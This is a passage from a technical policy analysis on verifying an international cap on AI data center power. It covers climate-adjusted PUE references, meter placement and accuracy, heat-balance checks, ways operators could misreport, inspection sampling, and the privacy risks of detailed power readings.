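Data center operators had asked for something close to a reference PUE. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact's *Comments on the Draft EU Data Centre Sustainability Rating Scheme* (2026) proposes a few climate zones based on cooling degree days, each with its own PUE thresholds. Operators would still publish their measured values, and a central body would calculate the adjusted class. The pact's own 2021 targets for new data centers are a PUE of 1.3 in cool climates and 1.4 in warm ones. Used as reference PUEs with an IT load target of 800 MW, these would give facility caps of 1,040 and 1,120 MW.

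The operators' argument is stronger for older air-cooled sites than for new AI sites. All the annual PUEs in the liquid-cooling simulations fall into class A or B. References of 1.3 and 1.4 would let most such sites run far above the target. Zones also have sharp borders, so a small difference in temperature could give two neighboring sites caps 80 MW apart. A continuous formula would avoid that.

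Cooling degree days are a crude basis for either method. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, counts only days with an average temperature of at least 24 °C and adds up the degrees above 21 °C. A site whose chillers start at 19 °C could run them throughout a 23 °C day without adding any degree days. The measure also ignores humidity, which limits evaporative cooling. But the EU database fills in the value from the site's location, so operators can't overstate how hot their sites are. A treaty should keep that feature.

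A drafter who borrows the EU's PUE definition needs to check that the ratio and the cap count the same energy. The draft includes fuel used for cooling. Suppose a site runs 800 MW of IT load, uses 60 MW of electricity for overhead and burns 200 MW of gas in absorption chillers, which use heat to produce cooling. Its PUE under the EU rules is 1,060 ÷ 800 = 1.325, and with that ratio its cap would be 1,060 MW. If the cap stayed at 1,060 MW but counted only electricity, the site could run about 986 MW of IT load, because the gas would raise the ratio but would not count toward the cap.

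The position of the IT meter also affects PUE. The July draft moved the meter to the racks, which should raise PUE values, although Linklaters expects the move to improve them. At the 1,000 MW example site, the PUE is 1.12 with the meter at the UPS output and 1.15 with it at the equipment. A reference calculated for one position would be wrong for a target at the other.

The EU is also considering binding limits. Mereu reports that they would require existing sites to have a PUE below 1.5 by 2030, and new sites to have a PUE below 1.3 by design and below 1.4 within three years of operation. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) lists the legislative proposal for the second quarter of 2027. The gap between 1.3 and 1.4 gives operators some room for partly filled halls and imperfect operation. In a cap with an IT load target of 800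 MW, the same 0.1 allowance would add 80 MW of facility power, so a treaty should withdraw it once the site is full.

Reported data could eventually supply better references, but Mereu cites an unnamed Commission official who said that only half of the roughly 770 sites required to report had done so in 2026. If the sites that reported were the more efficient ones, references based on their data would be too strict for the rest.

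### ASHRAE Standard 90.4 and NABERS

The data center design standard 90.4 from ASHRAE, the American society of heating, refrigerating and air-conditioning engineers, is a better model for a climate adjustment. It limits cooling energy and electrical losses separately. The mechanical load component is the energy for cooling and ventilation divided by IT energy, and its maximum depends on the climate zone. The limit on electrical losses doesn't depend on climate, because hot weather has little effect on a transformer or a UPS.

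A treaty could build its reference PUE the same way:

reference PUE = 1 + cooling allowance for the climate + electrical allowance + other overhead

With invented values of 0.06 for electrical losses and 0.01 for everything else, a cooling allowance of 0.08 gives the cool site its facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.15, and an allowance of 0.28 gives the hot site its ratio of 1.35. For an IT target of 800 MW, the cooling allowances are 64 MW and 224 MW. With a separate cooling allowance, negotiators could argue about cooling alone, and an operator in a hot country couldn't use the climate to excuse an inefficient UPS.

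ASHRAE's limits would need changes before a treaty could use them. An early addendum replaced limits based on design conditions with annual ones, which ASHRAE considers more accurate. For a cap in megawatts, though, design conditions are closer to what the drafters need. In the addendum, ASHRAE also calls its limits "still conservative" and says that sites can meet them with or without cooling by outside air. Easy limits are sensible in a building code, which sets a minimum standard, but in a power cap they would leave spare power for accelerators.

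The standard also had a boundary error. The simulations behind its mechanical limits covered the cooling of IT equipment but not the removal of heat from the UPS and other electrical losses, so ASHRAE loosened the limits (ASHRAE, 2024). At the 1,000 MW example site, the UPS alone gives off 27 MW of heat, and a chiller with a coefficient of performance of 3.9 would need 7 MW to remove it. Such an omission is easy to correct in a building code, but under a treaty, a government that benefited from it might refuse the change.

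Australia's building rating system, NABERS, gives data centers one to six stars based on their PUE. Its main relevance to a cap is that it rates different boundaries separately. iTnews' *NABERS for data centres* describes three original ratings: an infrastructure rating, which is in effect a twelve-month PUE; a whole-facility rating, which covers the building and its equipment together; and an IT rating, which compared energy use with storage and processing capacity.

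Processing capacity meant the number of server cores multiplied by their clock speed. That measure would fail for AI, because accelerators do most of the computing, while most of the cores it counts are in ordinary processors. The current NABERS page lists only the infrastructure and whole-facility ratings. The infrastructure rating suits a landlord, who controls the cooling but not the tenants' servers. A double limit could divide responsibility the same way, with the landlord liable for facility power and the tenants for the IT load.

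Australia also shows how a rating can become a requirement. iTnews' *Government to tighten data centre efficiency rules* reports that data centers hosting federal agencies must have a five-star rating from July 2025, though existing sites that can't be improved enough may have a loophole. A treaty will face similar requests for exceptions, and each exception would raise a site's cap.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

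The United States and the Soviet Union once had to apply the same limit at sites where the same reading meant different things. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in July 1974, prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. Each side checked the other mainly with distant seismometers, which record the strength of the shock waves and not the explosive yield. Analysts estimated the yield with a formula of this kind:

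seismic magnitude = site constant + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant depends on geology. Hot rock deep beneath the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, while the older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them better. Seismologists put the difference at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. With a difference of 0.35, an analyst who used the Nevada constant would overestimate a Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.9, so a legal 150-kiloton test would appear to be about 440 kilotons.

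The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had likely violated the limit, but many seismologists thought the correction for geology was too small. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

That summer the two governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment, with one nuclear explosion in Nevada in August and one in Kazakhstan in September. Each side measured both. The American method recorded how quickly the shock wave crushed and shortened a cable in a hole near the explosive. This gave the yield without relying on the geology between the site and a distant seismometer, so it could be compared with the seismic signals. A new protocol in 1990 provided for on-site yield measurements of tests planned above 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force that December.

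In a power cap, the facility meter corresponds to the distant seismometer and the PUE to the site constant. In a joint experiment, the parties could install temporary IT meters at a few sites in each country, compare their readings with those of the facility meters through a summer and a winter, and use the results to set the reference PUEs. They could then remove the IT meters, or keep them only where the cap is tightest.

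The data center version would be less reliable because, unlike geology, a cooling plant can be replaced after the inspectors leave. An operator can also run it badly during the experiment to get a higher reference value. One site can't represent a whole country either, because PUE varies widely within countries. The parties would have to repeat the measurements and choose the sites jointly.

The 1974 treaty also shows the problem with leaving calibration until later. Its original protocol required the parties to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests, but only on ratification, which didn't happen for sixteen years. Governments negotiating a power cap should run the joint measurements before they agree on the numbers. They could also copy the treaty parties' understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, since an unusually hot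 week can push a well-run site over its limit.

### Checklist for an adjustment clause

- The target IT load in megawatts, including whether it covers fans and pumps inside the racks.
- The source of the ratio: measured, taken from a reference table, or negotiated. A clause that uses measured PUE must also require IT meters.
- The period the ratio covers. An annual ratio goes with an energy cap, and a peak or temperature-dependent ratio with a cap in megawatts.
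- The energy that counts, with the same treatment of gas, purchased cooling and on-site generation in the ratio and in the cap.
- The position of the IT meter behind every reference value, stated as a category of the ISO/IEC standard.
- The climate data, from a named weather station or public dataset, and a rule for humidity.
- The cooling technology that each reference assumes, including whether the site may evaporate water and what happens to its cap in a drought.
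- A provisional ratio for new and half-empty sites, with the occupancy at which it ends.
- The highest IT load that a site may reach through better cooling, or a statement that the treaty sets no such limit.
- The revision dates, the changes to a site that trigger an earlier revision, and the time an operator has to comply with a lower cap.
- The measurement error and the number of accidental breaches that the parties will tolerate.
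- The body that decides disputes about a ratio, and the cap that applies until it decides.

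## Installing the meters and checking the readings

Once the parties have chosen a boundary, inspectors need a procedure that gives consistent results across sites. They draw the boundary on the site's electrical diagram, list every supply that crosses it, install and seal the meters, and set how often the meters record. Then they check whether the readings add up and visit the site to resolve any remaining questions.

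### Drawing the boundary and listing the supplies

Every large site has a single-line diagram, a plan that shows each transformer, switch, generator and main cable. The inspectors draw the metering boundary on it as a closed loop. Every line that crosses the loop needs a meter, and the operator has to report any new crossing before using it.

For a facility cap, the list should include supplies that are idle on the day of the visit, such as a spare grid feed, backup diesel generators or a cable from a neighboring site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that inspections may be needed to rule out hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. The list should also include pipes that bring in chilled water, hot water or steam, and cables that carry power out to other users.

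For an IT-load cap, the metering boundary runs around the racks and crosses thousands of cables. The parties could reduce that number by drawing the boundary around each computing hall and counting everything inside as IT load. The reading would then include the hall's lights and air handlers, which would penalize air-cooled sites somewhat, but an operator could no longer gain by labeling a rack in the hall as cooling equipment.

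### Placing and sealing the meters

At a large site, rings around the cables, called current transformers, supply the meter with a small current proportional to the full one, and similar devices scale down the voltage. The meter multiplies the two to calculate power. An error or fault in any of these parts changes the reading, so the seals have to cover the sensors and their wiring as well as the display.

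The inspecting government also worries that the operator will tamper with the meter, and the host worries that it contains a microphone or a transmitter. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same design, which should be simple, open to inspection and perhaps jointly developed. Inspectors would check a random sample of the enclosures for signs of tampering, and the host could take apart a random sample of the meters. Keeping the meters off the internet would make it harder to send data out or to sabotage many of them at once.

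At the grid connection, each party can afford to put its own meter on every cable. If the two readings for a cable differ by more than the meters' combined error, someone has to investigate. Doing the same at the racks of the 1,000 MW example site would take more than 13,000 meters.

### How accurate the meters must be

ISO/IEC requires energy meters of accuracy class 2 or better for measuring PUE and recommends class 1. A meter's class number is roughly its largest percentage error under normal conditions. At 1,000 MW, a class 1 meter can therefore be wrong by 10 MW, and a class 2 meter by 20 MW. Ten megawatts would run about 7,800 H100s at the 1.275 kW per chip used earlier, or 10,000 by Koopmanschap and Barten's rounder figure.

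Those classes are accurate enough for an efficiency report but not for a treaty. Utilities commonly bill very large customers with class 0.5 or 0.2 meters, and a facility cap should require the same. At class 0.2, the meter's error falls to 2 MW, although the current and voltage transformers add their own errors.

The treaty must also specify who gets the benefit of meter error. If a violation requires proof that the true power exceeded 1,000 MW, an operator with a class 1 meter can run at a reading of 1,010 MW. If the operator must instead prove compliance, the reading must stay below about 990 MW. The second rule gives operators a reason to buy more accurate meters.

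Errors matter more when a calculation combines two readings. If facility power and IT load each have an independent error of 1%, the PUE of the example site is uncertain by about 0.016. Hiding 80 racks on a cooling circuit would raise PUE by only 0.01, so class 1 meters could not reliably detect them. Changes over time are easier to measure because much of a meter's error stays the same from month to month.

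### The supercomputing community's measurement levels

Supercomputer owners have had to agree on such rules because they compete on efficiency. The Green500 ranks supercomputers by computing per watt, so an owner who leaves part of the machine out of the measurement moves up the list. The Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Working Group developed a common method with the Green500, the Top500 and the Green Grid, the industry group that created PUE. TOP500's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology* defines three levels of measurement quality.

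| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest meter error | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Computing equipment measured | 40 kW is enough | at least an eighth | all of it |
| Network | measured or estimated | measured or estimated | measured |
| Storage and other parts in use | not required | measured or estimated | measured |
| Basis of the result | average of power readings | average of power readings | total energy divided by time |

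A submission has to meet every requirement of its level, so one that uses an excellent meter on only a small part of the machine still counts as level 1. At the example site, 40 kW is about a third of one GB200 rack, and the owner would extrapolate from that measurement to 6,700 racks. That is reasonable for a test the owner wants to publish, but under a cap the operator would have an incentive to offer the least busy rack, so a treaty should start from level 3.

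It should also borrow the rule for equipment without a meter. At levels 1 and 2, an owner who estimates that equipment's power has to use the maximum in the manufacturer's specifications. Under a cap, if storage and network equipment drew 42 MW but had a combined rating of 60 MW, for instance, the operator would lose 18 MW of allowance until it installed the meters.

The method's rule for combining meters needs more caution. If several meters each measure an equal share of the machine, TOP500 divides their individual error by the square root of their number:

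combined error = error of one meter ÷ √(number of meters)

Four meters with errors of 2% together meet the 1% requirement, as do nine with errors of 3%. If each of the 6,700 racks, which together draw 828 MW, had a meter with an error of 2%, the total would be accurate to about 0.2 MW. But these figures assume that the errors are independent. If one factory calibrated all the meters to read 2% low, the total would be about 17 MW too low, enough to power about 130 racks. To catch such an error, inspectors should choose meters at random and have them tested in a laboratory that both sides trust.

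### The accelerators' own readings

Accelerators contain power sensors, but their readings may not be accurate enough to replace rack meters. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) compared the sensors of more than 70 Nvidia GPUs with an external meter. On the A100 and H100, the sensor samples power during only about a quarter of the running time, and the chip's draw can be quite different during the rest. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that GPU software typically returned only averages until Nvidia changed its driver in 2023, and that new values still arrive only about ten times a second.

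Some of the relevant chips also have no official error figure. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found no published accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter, so they used the 5% that Nvidia gives for much older chips. At the example site, where the accelerators draw 579 MW, a 5% error is 29 MW, the draw of about 24,000 accelerators.

Even accurate readings would pass through software that the operator controls. They are still a useful cross-check, because an operator who falsified them would have to keep hundreds of thousands of values consistent with the sealed meters upstream.

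### How often the meters record

A meter samples the power many times a second and stores averages less often. TOP500 requires at least one sample a second, and the average must include every sample so that the owner can't pick favorable moments. ISO/IEC prefers meters that add up energy continuously, but it lets existing sites use power meters that log automatically at least every five minutes.

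For an annual energy cap, a monthly reading of an energy counter is enough. For a cap in megawatts, the drafters could copy the 15-minute averages common in electricity billing. Under a 1,000 MW cap, a site could then draw 1,500 MW for five minutes if it drew 750 MW for the next ten. The excess hardly matters for training, because the total energy is the same as at a steady 1,000 MW, but it could strain the grid, so the utility may need its own limit for short peaks.

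All the meters also need synchronized clocks. If a large training run stops and the site's load drops by 300 MW, two meters whose clocks are a minute apart will record averages that differ by 20 MW for that 15-minute period, even though both measure power accurately.

Faster recording would help inspectors tell whether a site is training AI models, because the power draw of a training run often rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a facility-level meter that takes at least two readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of the runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases where the site was only answering users' requests.

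The result comes from simulated power data, and the method responds to any load with a similar rhythm. The simulation also assumes that the swings reach the meter unchanged, which on-site storage can prevent. Still, drafters can use the result to choose a recording interval. A five-minute average covers about 300 of these cycles and smooths them out, so drafters of a treaty that limits only power can choose slow recordings to keep this information from the inspectors. If the treaty also restricts training, they would want fast recordings.

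### Reconciling the totals

With the meters running, the inspectors check that the power entering the site equals the power that its parts use. For the example site:

900 MW from the grid + 100 MW from turbines = 870 MW of IT load + 73 MW for the cooling plant, lighting and offices + 57 MW of other overhead, mainly electrical losses

The losses should stay close to what the manufacturers' data predict at that load. If they appeared to jump from 57 to 80 MW, the most likely explanation would be an unmetered branch. But ordinary meter error could account for a gap of up to about 13 MW with class 1 meters, or below 3 MW with class 0.2 meters.

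This check can detect power that no branch meter recorded, but not power recorded under the wrong label. If IT racks are connected to a metered cooling circuit, for example, the sum of the readings stays the same. To find mislabeled power, the inspectors need evidence that doesn't come from electricity meters.

### The heat balance

Nearly all the electricity that the IT equipment uses becomes heat, and at a liquid-cooled site most of it leaves in water. The flow and the rise in temperature therefore give a second estimate of the power:

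heat in kW = flow in cubic meters per hour × temperature rise in °C × 1.163

Warming a cubic meter of water by 1 °C takes 1.163 kilowatt-hours of heat. Removing 100 MW with water that warms by 10 °C therefore requires 100,000 ÷ (10 × 1.163), or about 8,600 cubic meters an hour. Removing the heat from the whole 870 MW IT load would require about 75,000.

The heat meters belong on the water that leaves the computing halls, before it reaches a chiller, because a chiller turns the electricity it uses into heat, which it also releases outdoors. A chiller with a coefficient of performance of 3.9 that removes 100 MW of heat releases about 126 MW outdoors, so measuring there would overestimate the IT load by about a quarter. The inspectors also have to include the water that cools the air in the halls, since cold plates don't capture all the heat.

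The measured heat should match all the electricity used in the cooled rooms, not only the IT load. If the same water also cools the UPS rooms, for instance, the heat will include the 27 MW of UPS losses. Chilled-water tanks can delay the heat by hours, so a comparison over several days is safer than one over an afternoon. Additives typically lower the coolant's heat capacity by a few percent, so inspectors need a sample of the coolant.

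An error of 0.2 °C in a temperature rise of 10 °C is 2%, and the flow meter adds perhaps another 1%, so the estimate could be off by 26 MW at 870 MW of IT load. The heat balance would reveal a hidden hall of 100 MW but not 80 hidden racks. It also works poorly where outside air flows directly through the halls, because air speed and temperature vary too much across a large opening. The check is still worth having because an operator trying to defeat it would have to falsify the cooling system's readings to match the electrical ones.

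### Signs of misreporting

Metering the whole facility is likely to produce different errors from metering the IT load. Some are honest disagreements about definitions, and inspectors will often be unable to tell at first which ones these are.

| Cap | Problem | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Facility | Purchased chilled water missing from the total | The site's own chillers use too little power for the heat they supposedly remove |
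| Facility | Generator without a meter | The metered total is barely higher than the heat from the halls |
| Facility | Building shared with other users | An "office" load stays constant at night and on weekends |
| IT load | Computing equipment on cooling circuits | Cooling power doesn't fall as expected in cold weather |
| IT load | Racks that bypass the metered UPS | The racks' rated power, or the heat, far exceeds the reading |
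| IT load | Disputed pumps inside the racks | The reported IT load drops while facility power stays the same |

Suppose the example site buys chilled water to remove 87 MW of heat and doesn't report the purchase. On a day when its own chillers would have a coefficient of performance of 3.9, the cooling plant would draw 22 MW less electricity than expected for the site's total heat load. The operator might have a good explanation, such as using warmer water and dry coolers. Inspectors can settle the question by looking for pipes that cross the boundary and asking the cooling supplier for its heat-meter records.

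If the 100 MW of turbines had no meters, the reported total would be 900 MW while the water carried at least 870 MW of heat out of the halls, leaving at most 30 MW for all the cooling and electrical losses. The gas company's records would be another sign, because a turbine that turns 40% of its fuel into electricity needs 250 MW of gas, or 6,000 MWh a day, to generate 100 MW.

When a data center shares a building with other users, ISO/IEC lets the operator calculate the data center's total energy use only if meters on all the shared systems can separate it from the rest. A treaty could instead count the whole building's energy use until separate meters are in place. That would be unfair to an operator who shares a building with a hospital, but few sites large enough for a cap will share a building this way.

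Under an IT-load cap, the best time to check for racks on cooling circuits is in cold weather. Suppose the example site's chillers should account for 50 of the 73 MW on the cooling, lighting and office circuits in summer, and for none of it on a cold night. The reading should then fall to 23 MW. If it falls only to 33 MW, the other 10 MW is going to something that runs regardless of the weather. That could be a pump missing from the diagram, so the reading justifies an inspection but doesn't prove a violation.

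Racks that bypass the UPS are easy to notice at a site like Fairwater, where a meter at the UPS output would miss almost the whole load. They would be harder to notice at a site that moved only a few rows to another supply. Inspectors there can multiply the number of racks by their rated power, compare the result with the meter reading, and ask the operator to explain any large difference.

The dispute about pumps and fans inside the racks is more legal than technical, so a better meter can't resolve it. If the pumps and fans used 2.3% of the IT load, as in the earlier liquid-cooled example, an operator with an IT load of 870 MW would gain 20 MW by subtracting them.

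### Inspection visits

On the first visit, inspectors check that the diagram matches the building. They follow each main cable from the boundary to its meter, photograph the connections and apply the seals. They can then choose a rack and ask the operator to switch it off during planned maintenance. If the reading on the meter that supposedly covers the rack doesn't fall by the expected amount, the rack gets its power from somewhere else.

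Inspectors don't have to check every rack. If 80 of 6,780 racks are on the wrong circuit and the inspectors trace randomly chosen ones, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − 80 ÷ 6,780)ⁿ

where n is the number of racks they trace. A sample of 100 gives a 70% chance, and about 250 give 95%. The operator must not know the choice in advance, and the inspectors have to draw the sample from the racks they count in the halls, since a list from the operator could leave out the ones on the wrong circuit.

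Later visits can be shorter because inspectors mainly need to look for broken seals, new construction and differences between the logs and the reports. Cameras at the electrical rooms could reduce the number of visits. An unusual reading should lead to an unscheduled visit, much as Scher and colleagues propose an in-person inspection when a facility's power use is unusually high.

The amount of access depends on the boundary. The figures below are for the example site, assuming each distribution unit supplies about 2 MW.

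| Position of the meters | Number of meters | Where inspectors need to go |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connections and generators | about a dozen or two | substation, generators, site perimeter |
| Distribution output | about 440 | electrical rooms, with some cable tracing in the halls |
| Equipment input | at least 6,700 | every computing hall |
| Each accelerator | 482,400 | inside the servers |

Baker and colleagues similarly write that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center, while precisely measuring individual chips may require manufacturers to alter the servers. Meters closer to the chips record less of the electricity used by other equipment, so less has to be subtracted.

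### Power measurement in verification proposals

Most proposals for AI verification use power readings as supporting evidence for a limit on something other than power. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and four include devices outside the chips that monitor the chips' activity.

Baker and colleagues give power meters a larger role than most researchers do. They want to add up the computing that an operator declares and check that it explains nearly all the computing that took place. Power readings could help by showing how many hours the chips were active, how many operations they performed or whether their pattern of power use fits the declared work. Each method has unsolved problems, since a chip's utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%. They conclude that such meters suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly large error.

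Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that inspectors could identify the type of work from power use alone if a government were trying to deceive them. They consider it more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code. They also emphasize that physical inspection can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. This is encouraging for a power cap because most of the procedure above needs only ordinary meters and people.

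*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a government can observe on its own from what requires the other side's cooperation. Satellites and intelligence can show broadly how a country is investing in power infrastructure. Verifying rules about the computing inside a data center requires equipment installed there, and Harack and colleagues judge that such rules can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. A facility cap lies between these cases because it requires cooperation at the site's edge but sets no rules about what the chips compute.

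A sealed meter can prove that a site stayed below 1,000 MW, but the parties need other evidence if the treaty also limits the number of computing operations. In their study of the A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone only weakly constrain how much computing could be hidden, because the energy per operation varies so much.

Much closer access could also reveal work that isn't permitted. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 and took about 200,000 readings a second. He fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work so that it would raise an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training that he had mixed into permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

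The test used one chip and a very small model. It also depended on clean recordings of all the permitted work, so inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and occasionally run a known training job to check that the alarm still works. A government that refuses rack meters is unlikely to accept a sensor on every accelerator. But a few hundred sensors on randomly chosen chips might be a reasonable addition where a treaty bans training at a site.

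### What power readings can expose

Operators will resist these methods because the detailed power readings they need can also reveal secrets. A chip's power use depends on the operations it performs and even on the numbers it processes. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) summarizes earlier attacks that used power measurements on various kinds of chips to recover the structure of AI models, their weights and users' private inputs. An inspector with a fast sensor on an accelerator might therefore obtain secrets that the power cap was not supposed to expose.

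Those attacks measured power at or near a single chip. A facility meter adds up the power of hundreds of thousands of accelerators along with the cooling plant, so recovering a model's weights from its readings seems very unlikely. The readings could still show when a large training run started, how often the run failed and how quickly the site was growing, all of which would interest a competitor or a military planner.

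Scher and colleagues describe electricity data as less sensitive than other intelligence and easier to share. That is fair for monthly totals, but not for readings taken several times a second. The treaty should set different rules for each kind of data and specify the recording interval along with the meter.

Inspectors also need less data than the meters collect. They can check a cap in megawatts using only the month's highest 15-minute average, and an energy cap using only the counter's total. The detailed logs can stay in a sealed device at the site, where inspectors can read them under the operator's supervision if a total looks wrong. Baker and colleagues recommend this arrangement for power meters and note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses it at nuclear facilities.
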